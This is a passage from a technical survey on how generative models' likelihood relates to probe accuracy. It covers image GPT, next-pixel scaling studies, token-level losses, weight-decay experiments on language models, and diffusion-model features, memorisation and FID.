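Refitting a shared variance means setting it to the mean squared error on the first half. If the decoder outputs a variance for each pixel, the program can multiply all of them by one factor. The best factor is the average of $(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$ over held-out pixels, and the gain is again $\frac{1}{2}(r - 1 - \ln r)$ per dimension, with that average as $r$. One factor may not be enough if the decoder is overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others. In that case, the part of the network that predicts the variance needs retraining on held-out data. The split matters because a variance computed from the same image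 it scores does not define a valid density.

Suppose the training error is 0.03 at the best epoch and 0.01 at the later one, while the held-out error is 0.04 at both. If the variance is set to the training error, the poor fit adds 18 nats to the held-out reconstruction loss of a 784-pixel image at the best epoch and 633 nats at the later one. The loss is therefore 615 nats higher at the later epoch, and refitting the variance to the held-out error removes the whole difference. Any remaining difference in the ELBO must come from the rate.

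If the held-out error has risen as well, the second step is to train a new decoder to find out whether the decoder or the encoder is at fault. If the new decoder brings the error back to its earlier level, the code still holds the information and the old decoder had overfitted. If it does no better, the encoder has either discarded information or given the test images poorly placed codes.

The first two steps, refitting the variance and the decoder, cannot replace the probe. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) analyses a case in which a linear autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error on test data, yet a classifier on its features performs at chance. Nonlinear autoencoders have a higher test error, but classifiers on their features perform far better because those features capture hidden structure that contributes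 little to the reconstruction. Refitting would still favour the linear model by likelihood, and only the labelled task would show that its features are useless for this task.

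## Likelihood and probe accuracy as autoregressive models grow

The best evidence that likelihood and feature quality improve together comes from autoregressive models that treat each pixel value as a discrete symbol. These models have exact likelihoods, no decoder variance to overfit, and no latent code to collapse. Their features are hidden activations. As the models grow from tens of millions of parameters to more than a billion, both held-out likelihood and probe accuracy keep improving. But the studies showing this compare models of different sizes, and a bigger model often has better features than a smaller one with the same likelihood.

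### Predicting the next pixel

Next-pixel prediction works like the next-word prediction behind language models. The usual network is a Transformer, which computes activations for each position in a sequence from the positions before it. To score one image, a program goes through these steps:

1. It reads off the pixels row by row from the top left, which turns the image into a sequence.
2. At each position, the Transformer outputs a probability for every value that the next pixel could take. A mask hides the later pixels.
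3. The program records minus the logarithm of the probability of the value that actually occurred.
4. It adds up these costs over all the pixels.

The sum is the image's exact NLL. Training lowers the same sum, so the training objective and the density score are one quantity.

For the features, researchers average the activations of one layer over all the positions and train a linear probe on the averages.

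### Image GPT

In *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied this recipe and called the models image GPT, or iGPT. They shrank photographs to 32 × 32 pixels and reduced the colours to a palette of 512, so that each pixel became one symbol and each image a sequence of 1,024 symbols. They trained the three smaller models on ImageNet without its labels. They also trained the largest on 100 million web images, at a resolution of 64 × 64.

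| Model | Parameters | Layers | Resolution | ImageNet probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-S | 76 million | 24 | 32 × 32 | 41.9% |
| iGPT-M | 455 million | 36 | 32 × 32 | 54.5% |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 48 | 32 × 32 | 60.3% |
| iGPT-XL | 6.8 billion | 60 | 64 × 64 | 68.7% |

"Generative Pretraining from Pixels" tests whether better generative models learn better features by plotting probe accuracy against validation loss for its three smaller models, each saved at five points in training, from 65,000 steps to one million. Accuracy rose as loss fell in all three models, and the larger models ended with lower loss and higher accuracy. The plot leaves out iGPT-XL because it was trained on different data.

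The same plot shows that loss alone does not determine accuracy. At any given validation loss, the bigger models had better features than the smaller ones.

Probe accuracy rose with depth up to about the middle layer and then declined. On CIFAR-10, it was 2.4 percentage points lower at the final layer than at the best one. Chen, Radford and colleagues suggest that the early layers gather context into a global description of the image and the later layers turn it into a prediction for one pixel. If so, the layers that most directly produce the pixel predictions, and therefore the likelihood, have worse features than the middle layers.

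Image GPT also shows that a gap in probe accuracy can nearly disappear after fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network on labelled images. Chen, Radford and colleagues trained a second version of iGPT-L to fill in randomly hidden pixels. Its ImageNet probe accuracy was 6 points lower than that of the next-pixel version, but after fine-tuning the two were nearly level, at 66.5% and 66.3%.

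### When the loss curve flattens

A likelihood can seem to stop improving while classification still gets better. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained next-pixel Transformers of many sizes on about 100 million web images. For 32 × 32 images, the loss in nats per colour value followed

$$L(N) = 2.20 + \left(\frac{N}{63}\right)^{-0.13}$$

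where $N$ is the number of parameters. The constant 2.20 estimates the entropy of the images, and the other term, the reducible part, estimates the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model.

By this formula, going from 100 million to one billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.36 to 2.32, less than 2%. But the reducible part of the loss falls by about a quarter, and the total loss per image falls by about 124 nats, far more than the 6.9 nats in an ImageNet label.

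Henighan and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to classify 32 × 32 ImageNet images. The classification loss kept falling as a power law in model size, even at sizes where the generative loss had nearly levelled off. They take this as a strong sign that the last few nats hold much of the semantic information. That is possible, but larger networks may also learn better features, or fine-tune better, for reasons unrelated to those nats. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the generative loss fell only as model size increased.

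### The next-pixel scaling study at Google DeepMind

Yan and colleagues ran a more systematic version of this experiment, using probes on frozen features instead of fine-tuning. Training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is roughly 6 × parameters × pixels processed, so at a fixed budget a bigger model trains on fewer pixels. They asked which split between model size and data was best, and whether the best split depended on the score used to judge it.

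They used five compute budgets, from $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ to $7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs for 32 × 32 images. At each budget they trained a base Transformer and six variants, made by doubling or halving its depth, its width or both. They repeated these 35 runs at 16 × 16 and 64 × 64. The base models had 10 million to 449 million parameters. All were trained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million photographs with a long tail of rare subjects.

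Each model received three scores:

- **Next-pixel loss**, the NLL on held-out images.
- **Probe accuracy** on ImageNet, from the best layer and the best learning rate.
- **Completion quality.** The model saw the top half of an ImageNet image and drew the bottom half pixel by pixel. The score is the Fréchet distance between completed and real images in the feature space of DINOv2, so lower is better.

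For each budget and score, they fitted a parabola to the results to find the best model size, then fitted a power law across the budgets. With $C$ for compute, the results at 32 × 32 were:

| Score | Best model size | Best amount of data | Extra data for 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-pixel loss | $C^{0.55}$ | $C^{0.45}$ | 2.8 times |
| Probe accuracy | $C^{0.56}$ | $C^{0.44}$ | 2.8 times |
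| Completion quality | $C^{0.49}$ | $C^{0.51}$ | 3.2 times |

The exponents for loss and probe accuracy are almost the same, so a developer who scales up a model's size and data to minimize loss would use nearly the proportions that suit classification. Among the comparisons of likelihood with frozen features, this is the strongest evidence for a link, because compute is fixed within each budget and a model cannot do better on both measures simply by using more compute.

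Completion quality requires more data than classification. Yan and colleagues write that generation needs the data to grow three to five times faster than classification does. Their exponents alone imply a smaller difference, since ten times the compute calls for 3.2 times the data for completion and 2.8 times for classification. Their projections come closer to the claim if it refers to the amount of data rather than its growth rate. At $10^{24}$ FLOPs and 32 × 32 pixels, the best plan for completion uses 16.4 billion images, four times as many as the 4.1 billion for classification.

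When Yan and colleagues refitted the 32 × 32 results to compare resolutions, the exponent of model size for classification fell from 0.56 to 0.53. That drop is three times the gap between the exponents for loss and classification, so it is unclear from these data whether the two differ. The gap between classification and completion remained after the refit, with exponents of 0.53 and 0.48.

An exponent also describes only how the best model size grows with budget, so two scores can have the same exponent but different best sizes at every budget. The study does not show how well loss predicts accuracy among models of the same size.

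As resolution increased from 16 × 16 to 64 × 64, the exponent of model size for classification rose from 0.46 to 0.66, so larger images favour larger models. Going from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 improved accuracy only slightly at the highest budgets but clearly improved completion quality. Much of what a model must predict in a larger image is texture, which matters for generating the image but much less for classifying the object.

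### The check run, and how far it goes

Yan and colleagues tested their projections by training models with five times the largest budget, $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. They projected a probe accuracy of 46.39% and got 46.41%. For completion, they projected a Fréchet distance of 244 and got 240. The close match in accuracy confirms that it is predictable from compute, but they didn't test whether it is predictable from likelihood.

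The best accuracy is low in absolute terms. Yan and colleagues estimate that next-pixel prediction would need about $10^{24}$ FLOPs to reach around 80% accuracy. They put masked autoencoders (MAE) at about that accuracy with $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, and DINO, which trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image, with about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$. Next-pixel prediction would therefore need more than 2,000 times the compute of MAE and nearly 5,000 times that of DINO. Neither MAE nor DINO computes a likelihood for whole images.

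The estimate is a long extrapolation. Projected accuracy at 32 × 32 rises by about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, from 60.1% at $10^{22}$ FLOPs to 79.0% at $10^{24}$, which is nearly 3,000 times the compute used in the check run. The rise must eventually slow because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

Next-pixel models trained with similar compute can still differ in probe accuracy. By the rule of 6 × parameters × pixels, iGPT-M took about $3.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs to train, almost the same as the check run, but it reached 54.5% at the same resolution, 8 points higher. This is probably partly because iGPT-M was trained on ImageNet, which was also used to score both probes, while the check run was trained on JFT-300M. The palette of 512 colours may also have helped. Training data can therefore matter as much for probe accuracy as several times more compute.

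### Likelihoods over different targets

Many recent systems predict compressed symbols, called tokens, instead of pixels. Their losses are often much lower, but they are not comparable with pixel likelihoods. Suppose a fixed rule turns an image $x$ into tokens $t$. Then

$$-\log p(x) = -\log p(t) - \log p(x \mid t)$$

The loss of a token model is only the first term of an image's negative log-likelihood. The second is the number of bits needed to encode the details that the tokens leave out. If every image were given the same token, the first term would fall to zero even though the model had learned nothing about images.

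The estimates of Henighan and colleagues show the size of the effect. They fitted the lowest loss that any model could reach for several versions of the same collection of photographs:

| What the model predicts | Symbols per image | Estimated minimum loss (nats per image) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels, three colours each | 3,072 | 6,806 |
| 64 × 64 image as a 16 × 16 grid of codes | 256 | 1,047 |
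| 64 × 64 image as a 32 × 32 grid of codes | 1,024 | 3,246 |

The last two rows describe the same 64 × 64 images, but the minimum is three times as high for the finer grid because it keeps more detail. A model with a loss of 1,100 on the coarse grid is therefore not better at density estimation than one with a loss of 3,300 on the fine grid. Dividing by the number of symbols does not make the losses comparable, because a symbol represents a different amount of the image on each grid.

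D-iGPT, introduced by Ren, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Rejuvenating image-GPT as Strong Visual Representation Learners*, divides an image into four large regions and trains a network to predict the features of the next region from the ones before it. The features come from CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with captions. The loss is based on the cosine similarity between predicted and actual features, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. With an added assumption about the spread of the errors, one could read this loss as a likelihood, much as one can read squared error as a likelihood by assuming a fixed variance. But that likelihood would be over directions in CLIP's feature space, so it would give no density for the image.

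They compared targets using a medium-sized vision Transformer, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet after pretraining:

| Prediction target | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 82.0% |
| Codes from a compression network | 82.3% |
| DINO features | 84.7% |
| CLIP features | 86.2% |

The versions with DINO and CLIP features also had a second loss, which trained the network to reproduce the features of regions it could already see. Replacing pixels with CLIP features raised accuracy by 4.2 points. But training the network only to copy CLIP's features, without predicting the next region, gave 84.9%, so most of the gain came from CLIP. Ren and colleagues got their best linear probe accuracy, 85.9%, from a larger model pretrained on 14 million images. That is far above any next-pixel model, but it is not evidence that a better density model of images has better features.

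### Why size confounds the comparison

Suppose probe accuracy $A$ depends on both the loss $L$ and the number of parameters $N$. When a study increases the size, the loss changes too, and the total effect on accuracy is

$$\frac{dA}{dN} = \frac{\partial A}{\partial L}\,\frac{dL}{dN} + \frac{\partial A}{\partial N}$$

The first term is the part of the accuracy gain that comes from lower loss. The second is the part that comes from everything else a bigger network brings, such as wider layers and more features for the probe to use. A study that compares models of different sizes measures the sum of the two. Even if the first term were zero, accuracy would still rise as loss fell, because increasing model size improves both.

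An invented example makes the problem concrete. Take two small, two medium and two large models:

| Size | Loss | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.00 | 40% |
| Small | 2.98 | 39% |
| Medium | 2.90 | 50% |
| Medium | 2.88 | 49% |
| Large | 2.80 | 60% |
| Large | 2.78 | 59% |

Across all six models, loss and accuracy have a correlation of −0.98, but within each size the model with the lower loss has the worse features. A developer who used loss to choose between two large models would therefore pick the worse one.

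Real image models probably lie between this example and a case where accuracy depends only on loss. In the image GPT plot, accuracy rose as loss fell within a single model, so size was constant. But training time varied, and more training may improve features in ways that the loss does not capture. A clean test would fix size and compute, vary something else, and compare loss and accuracy. Researchers have mostly run such tests on language models.

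### Text models with the same size or the same loss

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained groups of language models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. Models in a group had the same size, design and data and differed only in weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Within groups, models with lower loss tended to do better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, but there were clear exceptions.

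Validation loss and performance after fine-tuning diverged most sharply in one-billion-parameter models trained on 140 tokens per parameter, seven times the usual amount. A weight decay of 0.1 gave the best validation loss, 2.6088. Weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 gave worse losses, 2.6208 and 2.7064, but noticeably better performance after fine-tuning. In four of the five groups, the best weight decay for fine-tuned reasoning was higher than the best for loss.

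Han and colleagues also trained linear probes on frozen activations to classify the sentiment of film reviews and the topic of news articles. Accuracy generally rose with weight decay at every layer, in all five groups. In the heavily trained group, stronger weight decay therefore made the likelihood worse and the features better. Each group has at most ten models, so the correlations are only suggestive, but the counterexamples do not depend on them.

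An older experiment held the loss almost constant instead. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, generated artificial text from a known grammar, so they could compute the lowest possible loss, 3.196. Their Transformers learned to fill in a hidden word from the words around it. This gives a loss per word, not a likelihood of the whole text, but it is also a measure of how well the model fits a probability distribution. Linear probes then had to recover two properties of the hidden grammar:

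| Features | Loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to damage the features | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The true word probabilities themselves | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The exact probabilities in the third row give the lowest possible loss but are the worst features. A probe on them did worse than a probe on the activations of a Transformer that had only approximated those probabilities.

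Liu and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On the grammar data, larger models had probe accuracy up to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones at nearly the same loss, which is direct evidence for the second term in the equation. They link the gain to flatness, meaning that the loss changes little when the weights move slightly. Flatness and probe accuracy increased together as the models grew. Models with nearly equal losses can differ in this way, as Nielsen and colleagues proved for models with nearly equal output probabilities.

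The best recent evidence on the other side is *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). They trained language models with 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text. Plotted against validation loss, the benchmark results of all the models fell on a single curve, whatever their size or training data. They conclude that loss predicts downstream ability regardless of the training setting.

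The design limits that conclusion in two ways. Qin and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, which removes the variation that Han and colleagues studied. One of the two benchmark scores in Qin and colleagues' study was also a likelihood measure, the number of bits the model needed to encode the correct answer. The other was ordinary accuracy on five tasks, so the result is still good evidence that size and data affect loss and task performance together, although the study did not use probes.

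Likelihood and accuracy are less closely related when model size is fixed. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight models with 150 million parameters each. All seven that trained on altered copies of the text beat the baseline on average accuracy, so lower loss helped overall. But the model with the lowest loss ranked second in accuracy, at 42.9%, only 1.9 points above the baseline.

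Differences in architecture can also cause likelihood and downstream accuracy to diverge. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a standard Transformer had a slightly lower training loss than a new design called KEEL, but KEEL did better on downstream tasks. Training loss is a less reliable measure of density estimation than held-out loss, so this is weaker evidence than the weight decay result.

The same doubt applies to protein and chemistry models, because their downstream tasks can differ greatly from their training data. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Lourie and colleagues in which only 39% of 46 downstream tasks improved predictably with scale. The rest showed no trend, an uneven trend or a decline. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) questions the common rule that lower pretraining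 loss means better transfer. It suggests the rule persists partly because much of the literature studies pretraining and downstream performance separately.

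## Generation and representation quality during diffusion training

A bigger network improves both likelihood and features, so comparing models of different sizes leaves it unclear whether better likelihood leads to better features. Following a single network through training avoids this problem, and several groups have done this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

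Three scores matter in these studies, and they can move in different directions. The held-out loss, the network's error when denoising images outside its training set, is the closest of the three to a likelihood. FID compares generated images with real ones, and probe accuracy measures the quality of the features. Papers on diffusion often report FID as "generation quality" and omit the held-out loss, so a link between FID and feature quality may not hold for likelihood.

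### Reading features from a denoising network

Each training step takes a clean image $x_0$, a noise level $t$ between 1 and some maximum $T$ (often 1,000), and Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$. The program mixes them into

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t\varepsilon$$

and the network, given $x_t$ and $t$, predicts $\varepsilon$. At $t = 1$ the image is almost clean, and at $t = T$ it is almost pure noise. The signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{SNR}(t) = \alpha_t^2/\sigma_t^2$, falls as $t$ rises.

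The noised images are as large as the original, so the model has no compact code to use as a representation. Researchers instead average a layer's hidden activations over all positions, as they do for next-pixel models, but they must also choose how much noise to add to the input image. They train a linear probe for every combination of noise level and layer and keep the most accurate one.

In *Denoising Diffusion Autoencoders are Unified Self-supervised Learners*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) searched for the layer and noise level that gave the best features in U-Nets, networks that shrink an image to a small grid (the encoder) and then enlarge it (the decoder). On CIFAR-10, the best features came from the middle of the decoder, with a little noise added to the image. Their best linear probe reached 95.9% accuracy, close to the 96.3% of a similarly sized network trained directly on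 the labels.

The choice of layer can matter far more than the choice of noise level. Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026), in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, trained a U-Net without labels on grey-scale microscope images of plankton from 70 classes. They then probed 12 points in the decoder. The table gives the probe accuracy for the last block at each resolution:

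| Decoder resolution | $t = 1$ | $t = 25$ | $t = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 92.1% | 92.4% | 91.7% |
| 32 × 32 | 90.2% | 91.1% | 91.0% |
| 64 × 64 | 75.0% | 72.1% | 79.0% |
| 128 × 128 | 49.8% | 41.4% | 30.1% |

Downstream accuracy drops sharply in the layers near the output, where the network turns its activations into a prediction for every pixel. Image GPT also had worse features in its last layers than in its middle ones.

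Noise levels outside this low range also matter, and very noisy inputs give poor features. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* why accuracy often peaks at a moderate noise level. In their simplified data, each class has its own small set of directions in which its images vary strongly. Images also vary weakly, with standard deviation $\delta$, in directions unrelated to their class. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal denoiser multiplies the class component by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ and the irrelevant component by $\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$.

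When $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the denoiser keeps 96% of the class component and 50% of the irrelevant one. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 lowers these to 50% and 4%. More noise therefore removes proportionally more of the irrelevant detail than of the class component. With too much noise, however, the denoiser no longer reliably selects the right class's directions and blends several classes, so feature quality falls again. Probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a reduced ImageNet followed the predicted rise and fall.

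### How the denoising loss relates to a likelihood

A diffusion model is a VAE with an unusual encoder. The codes are the noised images $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and the encoder only adds noise, so it has nothing to learn. The negative ELBO is then a sum over steps, plus one term for the last step back to the clean image and one constant that training cannot change. Each step contributes the KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance, which reduces to a squared error:

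$$\frac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)-\mathrm{SNR}(t)\big]\,\|x_0-\hat{x}_0\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_0$ is the clean image that the network's prediction implies. An error in the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ produces an error in the image, with $\|x_0-\hat{x}_0\|^2 = \|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\|^2/\mathrm{SNR}(t)$, so the same term equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\mathrm{SNR}(t-1)}{\mathrm{SNR}(t)}-1\right]\|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon\|^2$$

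For small steps, the bracket is the fall in log-SNR, so the likelihood bound weights every unit of log-SNR equally. A denoising loss with other weights is still a sensible training objective, but in general it does not bound the likelihood of the images.

Most training recipes use other weights. *Elucidating Representation Degradation Problem in Diffusion Model Training* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss with a single number that combines a noise level's weight, how often training samples it and how fast the schedule passes through it. Sampling a noise level twice as often has the same effect on the average loss as doubling its weight. The paper also splits the error at each noise level into two parts. One part remains even for a perfect predictor, much as the entropy of the data remains in an NLL, and the other is the extra error from the network's imperfect predictions.

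The loss weights determine how a network divides its limited capacity among noise levels, because it shares its parameters across all of them. With unlimited capacity, the weights would hardly matter, because the best predictor at each noise level is the same however that level is weighted.

The plankton model's training loss weights noise levels very differently from the likelihood bound. On the model's noise schedule, the bound weights an error at $t = 25$ about ten times as heavily as one at $t = 500$. The training loss multiplies each squared error by $\min(\mathrm{SNR}, 5)/\mathrm{SNR}$. The SNR at $t = 25$ is about 400, so an error there gets a weight of about 1/80, compared with 1 at $t = 500$. Before allowing for how often training draws each level, the relative weight of the two errors differs by a factor of about 800 between the bound and the loss. A model that denoised better at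 moderate noise but worse at low noise could therefore lower this loss while its likelihood bound got worse.

Moving the loss weights away from those of the likelihood improved the features. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues compared their loss with one that weights every diffusion step equally. With their loss, the probe was slightly more accurate on nearly clean images and kept its accuracy as the noise increased, while with equal weights its accuracy fell steadily. They argue that errors on almost clean images lead the network to learn more about background texture and sensor artefacts than about the organism's shape.

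### Cases where FID and features improve together

Xiang and colleagues tested the link between sample quality and feature quality by weakening a diffusion model. They trained the same U-Net on CIFAR-10 with 1,000, 512, 256 and 64 noise levels, and with only the upper or lower half of the usual noise range. They saved each model at up to six points between 150 and 2,000 epochs. Until the models began to overfit, those with lower FID had higher probe accuracy, and the full model was best on both.

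A stronger model also had better samples and better features. Probe accuracy rose from 88.5% with Xiang and colleagues' basic diffusion model to 95.9% with one that used EDM, an improved training method. The EDM network was larger, though, and trained on augmented images, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparisons across model sizes.

The model with 64 noise levels was an exception. It could not generate meaningful images, but its features were better than those of the other weakened models. All the weakened models were less than three percentage points below the full model at its best. Xiang and colleagues suggest that different noised versions of an image act like different crops or colour changes of it. A network that must recover the same image from all of them learns features that don't depend on the differences, and 64 versions may be plenty for that.

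Li, Zhang and colleagues found that generation and representation quality rose and fell together in a harder setting, with only 4,096 training images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. At each point in training, they compared FID with the best probe accuracy across noise levels. FID first fell and then rose, while accuracy first rose and then fell. Because lower FID is better, this negative correlation means that both measures improved and then worsened at about the same time.

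Yao and colleagues got better samples and better features by changing the loss weights on the noise levels. They start from the part of the denoising error that no predictor can remove. Its effect on the network's parameters averages to zero over many training steps, but it still pushes them in a random direction at each step. Because all noise levels share those parameters, hard noise levels keep disturbing the features at easy ones. The theory assumes the network is linear in its parameters around a fixed point, which is only roughly true of real networks. Under the theory, noise levels with less predictable targets should get smaller loss weights, and the method approximates this rule with a simple formula.

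On ImageNet, a Transformer with 675 million parameters reached an FID of 15.0 after 400,000 steps with the new loss weights, compared with 19.5 for the standard version. Yao and colleagues also report higher linear probe accuracy at three noise levels than SiT, a closely related model, even though SiT trained for 1,400 passes through the data and theirs for 800. They don't report held-out likelihoods, and the new weights differ from those in the likelihood bound.

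### Overfitting and memorisation

A diffusion model that trains for too long on too few images starts to reproduce them. The training loss gives no warning of this. If the program trained only on the images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a denoiser that returns a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\alpha_t x_i\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

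At low noise, nearly all the weight goes to the closest training image, so this model can generate only copies. Given a noisy version of a new image, it returns a training image instead, so its held-out loss at low noise is very high. Its likelihood on new images is as bad as that of a VAE decoder with a badly overfitted variance. FID can fail to detect the copying, because the copies are real images and their average features may match those of the reference set.

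The plankton study, which tracked all three scores, is the clearest case of this. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues trained for 250 epochs on 28,000 images, some of them altered copies of others. The held-out loss reached its minimum around epoch 100 and then rose slowly, while FID kept improving to the end. Probe accuracy was 92.4% at the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss and 88.1% at a later, overfitted checkpoint with a better FID, which means the later model made over 50% more errors. Choosing between these checkpoints by held-out loss would therefore have given better features than choosing by FID.

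The plankton result is the best evidence among the diffusion studies that a loss related to density estimation can track feature quality where FID fails. It comes from one dataset and two checkpoints, and the loss is the reweighted one, so the likelihood bound might have started to worsen at a different epoch. The size of the drop in accuracy may also depend on the noise level at which the probe reads the features. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that once a model has memorised its data, accuracy falls steadily as noise increases instead of peaking at a moderate noise level. If the plankton probes used $t = 25$ for both checkpoints, a cleaner input might have recovered some of the lost accuracy.

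Xiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where probe accuracy started to decline after about 1,000 epochs while FID kept improving. They suggest that the network learns the content of images first and later uses its capacity for details too fine to see. They chose the checkpoints with the lowest FID for their main comparisons, so their reported accuracies may be lower than the best these models reached.

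The table shows what happened late in training in the three experiments. A dash means that the main text gives no such curve.

| Experiment | Training images | Held-out loss | FID | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | – | Still improving | Getting worse |
| Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues, plankton | 28,000 | Getting worse | Still improving | Getting worse |
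| Li, Zhang and colleagues, part of CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | – | Getting worse | Getting worse |

Probe accuracy declines in all three, but FID gets worse only in the smallest dataset. One likely reason is that the training images represent the reference set better in some datasets than in others. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues note that their training and validation images look much alike, since plankton of one class vary little, so a generator that copies its training data still scores well. Copies of 4,096 varied photographs are a poorer match for the whole of CIFAR-10. FID can therefore worsen along with probe accuracy throughout memorisation on one dataset but not on another.

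Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles*, propose a way to watch for memorisation without labels, generated images or a held-out set. Their measure, the Invariant Contamination Ratio (ICR), asks how much of the variation in the features comes from differences between images and how much from random changes to the same image. To compute it, a program does the following:

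1. It makes two altered copies of each training image, with random crops, flips and colour changes, and adds noise to both.
2. It reads the features $h_1$ and $h_2$ of the two copies from a fixed layer.
3. It estimates the covariance of the random part, $\Sigma_\xi = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Cov}(h_1-h_2)$, and of the stable part, $\Sigma_s = \mathrm{Cov}\big(\tfrac{h_1+h_2}{2}\big) - \tfrac{1}{4}\mathrm{Cov}(h_1-h_2)$.
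4. With $d$ feature dimensions, it computes

$$\mathrm{ICR} = \frac{1}{1+\frac{1}{d}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_\xi^{-1}\Sigma_s\big)}$$

The ICR is 0.25 if the stable variation is on average three times the random variation, and 0.5 if they are equal. Lower values are better. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the ICR was lowest at the noise level where probe accuracy was highest.

With plenty of data, the ICR also followed FID during training. Both fell steadily for a model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and for one trained on all 1.28 million from ImageNet. When Li, Jia and colleagues trained on only 4,096 images from CIFAR-10, or on 10,000 and 20,000 images from ImageNet at two resolutions, the ICR fell and then rose again. In each case, they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as memorised if it closely resembled a training image in a separate network's feature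 space. The share of memorised images stayed near zero until after the ICR reached its minimum.

The ICR has two parts, the stable and the random variation in the features. In the model trained on all of CIFAR-10, the stable variation kept growing and the random variation grew only slightly. In the model trained on 4,096 images, the stable variation levelled off while the random variation kept growing, so the added capacity went to the peculiarities of single images.

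This makes the ICR a plausible signal for early stopping, which means ending training before the model memorises. But the experiments with little data compare the ICR with memorisation, not with FID or probe accuracy over the course of training. They show that the features changed before copying set in, but not that a classifier would have got worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest using probe accuracy as the stopping signal, which is more direct but needs labels. Held-out loss needs no labels, but it does need images kept out of training, which is a serious drawback when there are only a few thousand.

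### Turning a diffusion model into a denoising autoencoder

FID and feature quality can diverge because overfitting damages the features, or because a developer changes the model's design. In *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the modern parts of a strong image generator one by one until the model was close to a classical denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to clean up corrupted images.

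They started from DiT-L, a diffusion Transformer with 24 layers, and treated the first 12 as the encoder. A separate network called a tokenizer compresses each image before DiT processes it. Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it. They trained all models on ImageNet for 400 epochs.

| Change | Linear probe accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 11.6 |
| Stop giving the network the class label | 62.5% | 30.9 |
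| Remove the tokenizer's perceptual loss | 58.4% | 54.3 |
| Remove the tokenizer's adversarial loss | 59.0% | 75.6 |
| Spend less training on very noisy images | 63.4% | 93.2 |

FID got worse at every step and ended eight times as high, while accuracy ended 5.9 points above where it began. The model with the best samples had the worst features, and the model with the worst samples had the best. (The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the second row, 62.1% and 34.2.)

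The original model receives the class label as an input, which improves its samples. Chen, Liu and colleagues suspect that a network given the label has less need to infer it from the image. Removing the label improved probe accuracy by five points, although conditioning on it could improve the likelihood by at most 6.9 nats per image.

The perceptual loss trains the tokenizer to match the activations of a network that learned from ImageNet labels, so it adds class information to the compressed images. Removing this loss lowered accuracy by about four points. The adversarial loss trains the tokenizer against a second network that learns to detect its reconstructions, which makes them look sharper. This loss affected FID but had little effect on the features.

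The last step is the cleanest comparison because it changed only the noise schedule and kept the same images, tokenizer and network. The old schedule spent many steps on very noisy images, and the new one spends more on cleaner images. Probe accuracy rose by 4.4 points and FID got worse by 17.6. Yao and colleagues also shifted training effort between noise levels, and both scores improved. Such shifts can therefore improve both scores, or improve one and worsen the other, depending on which noise levels get more training.

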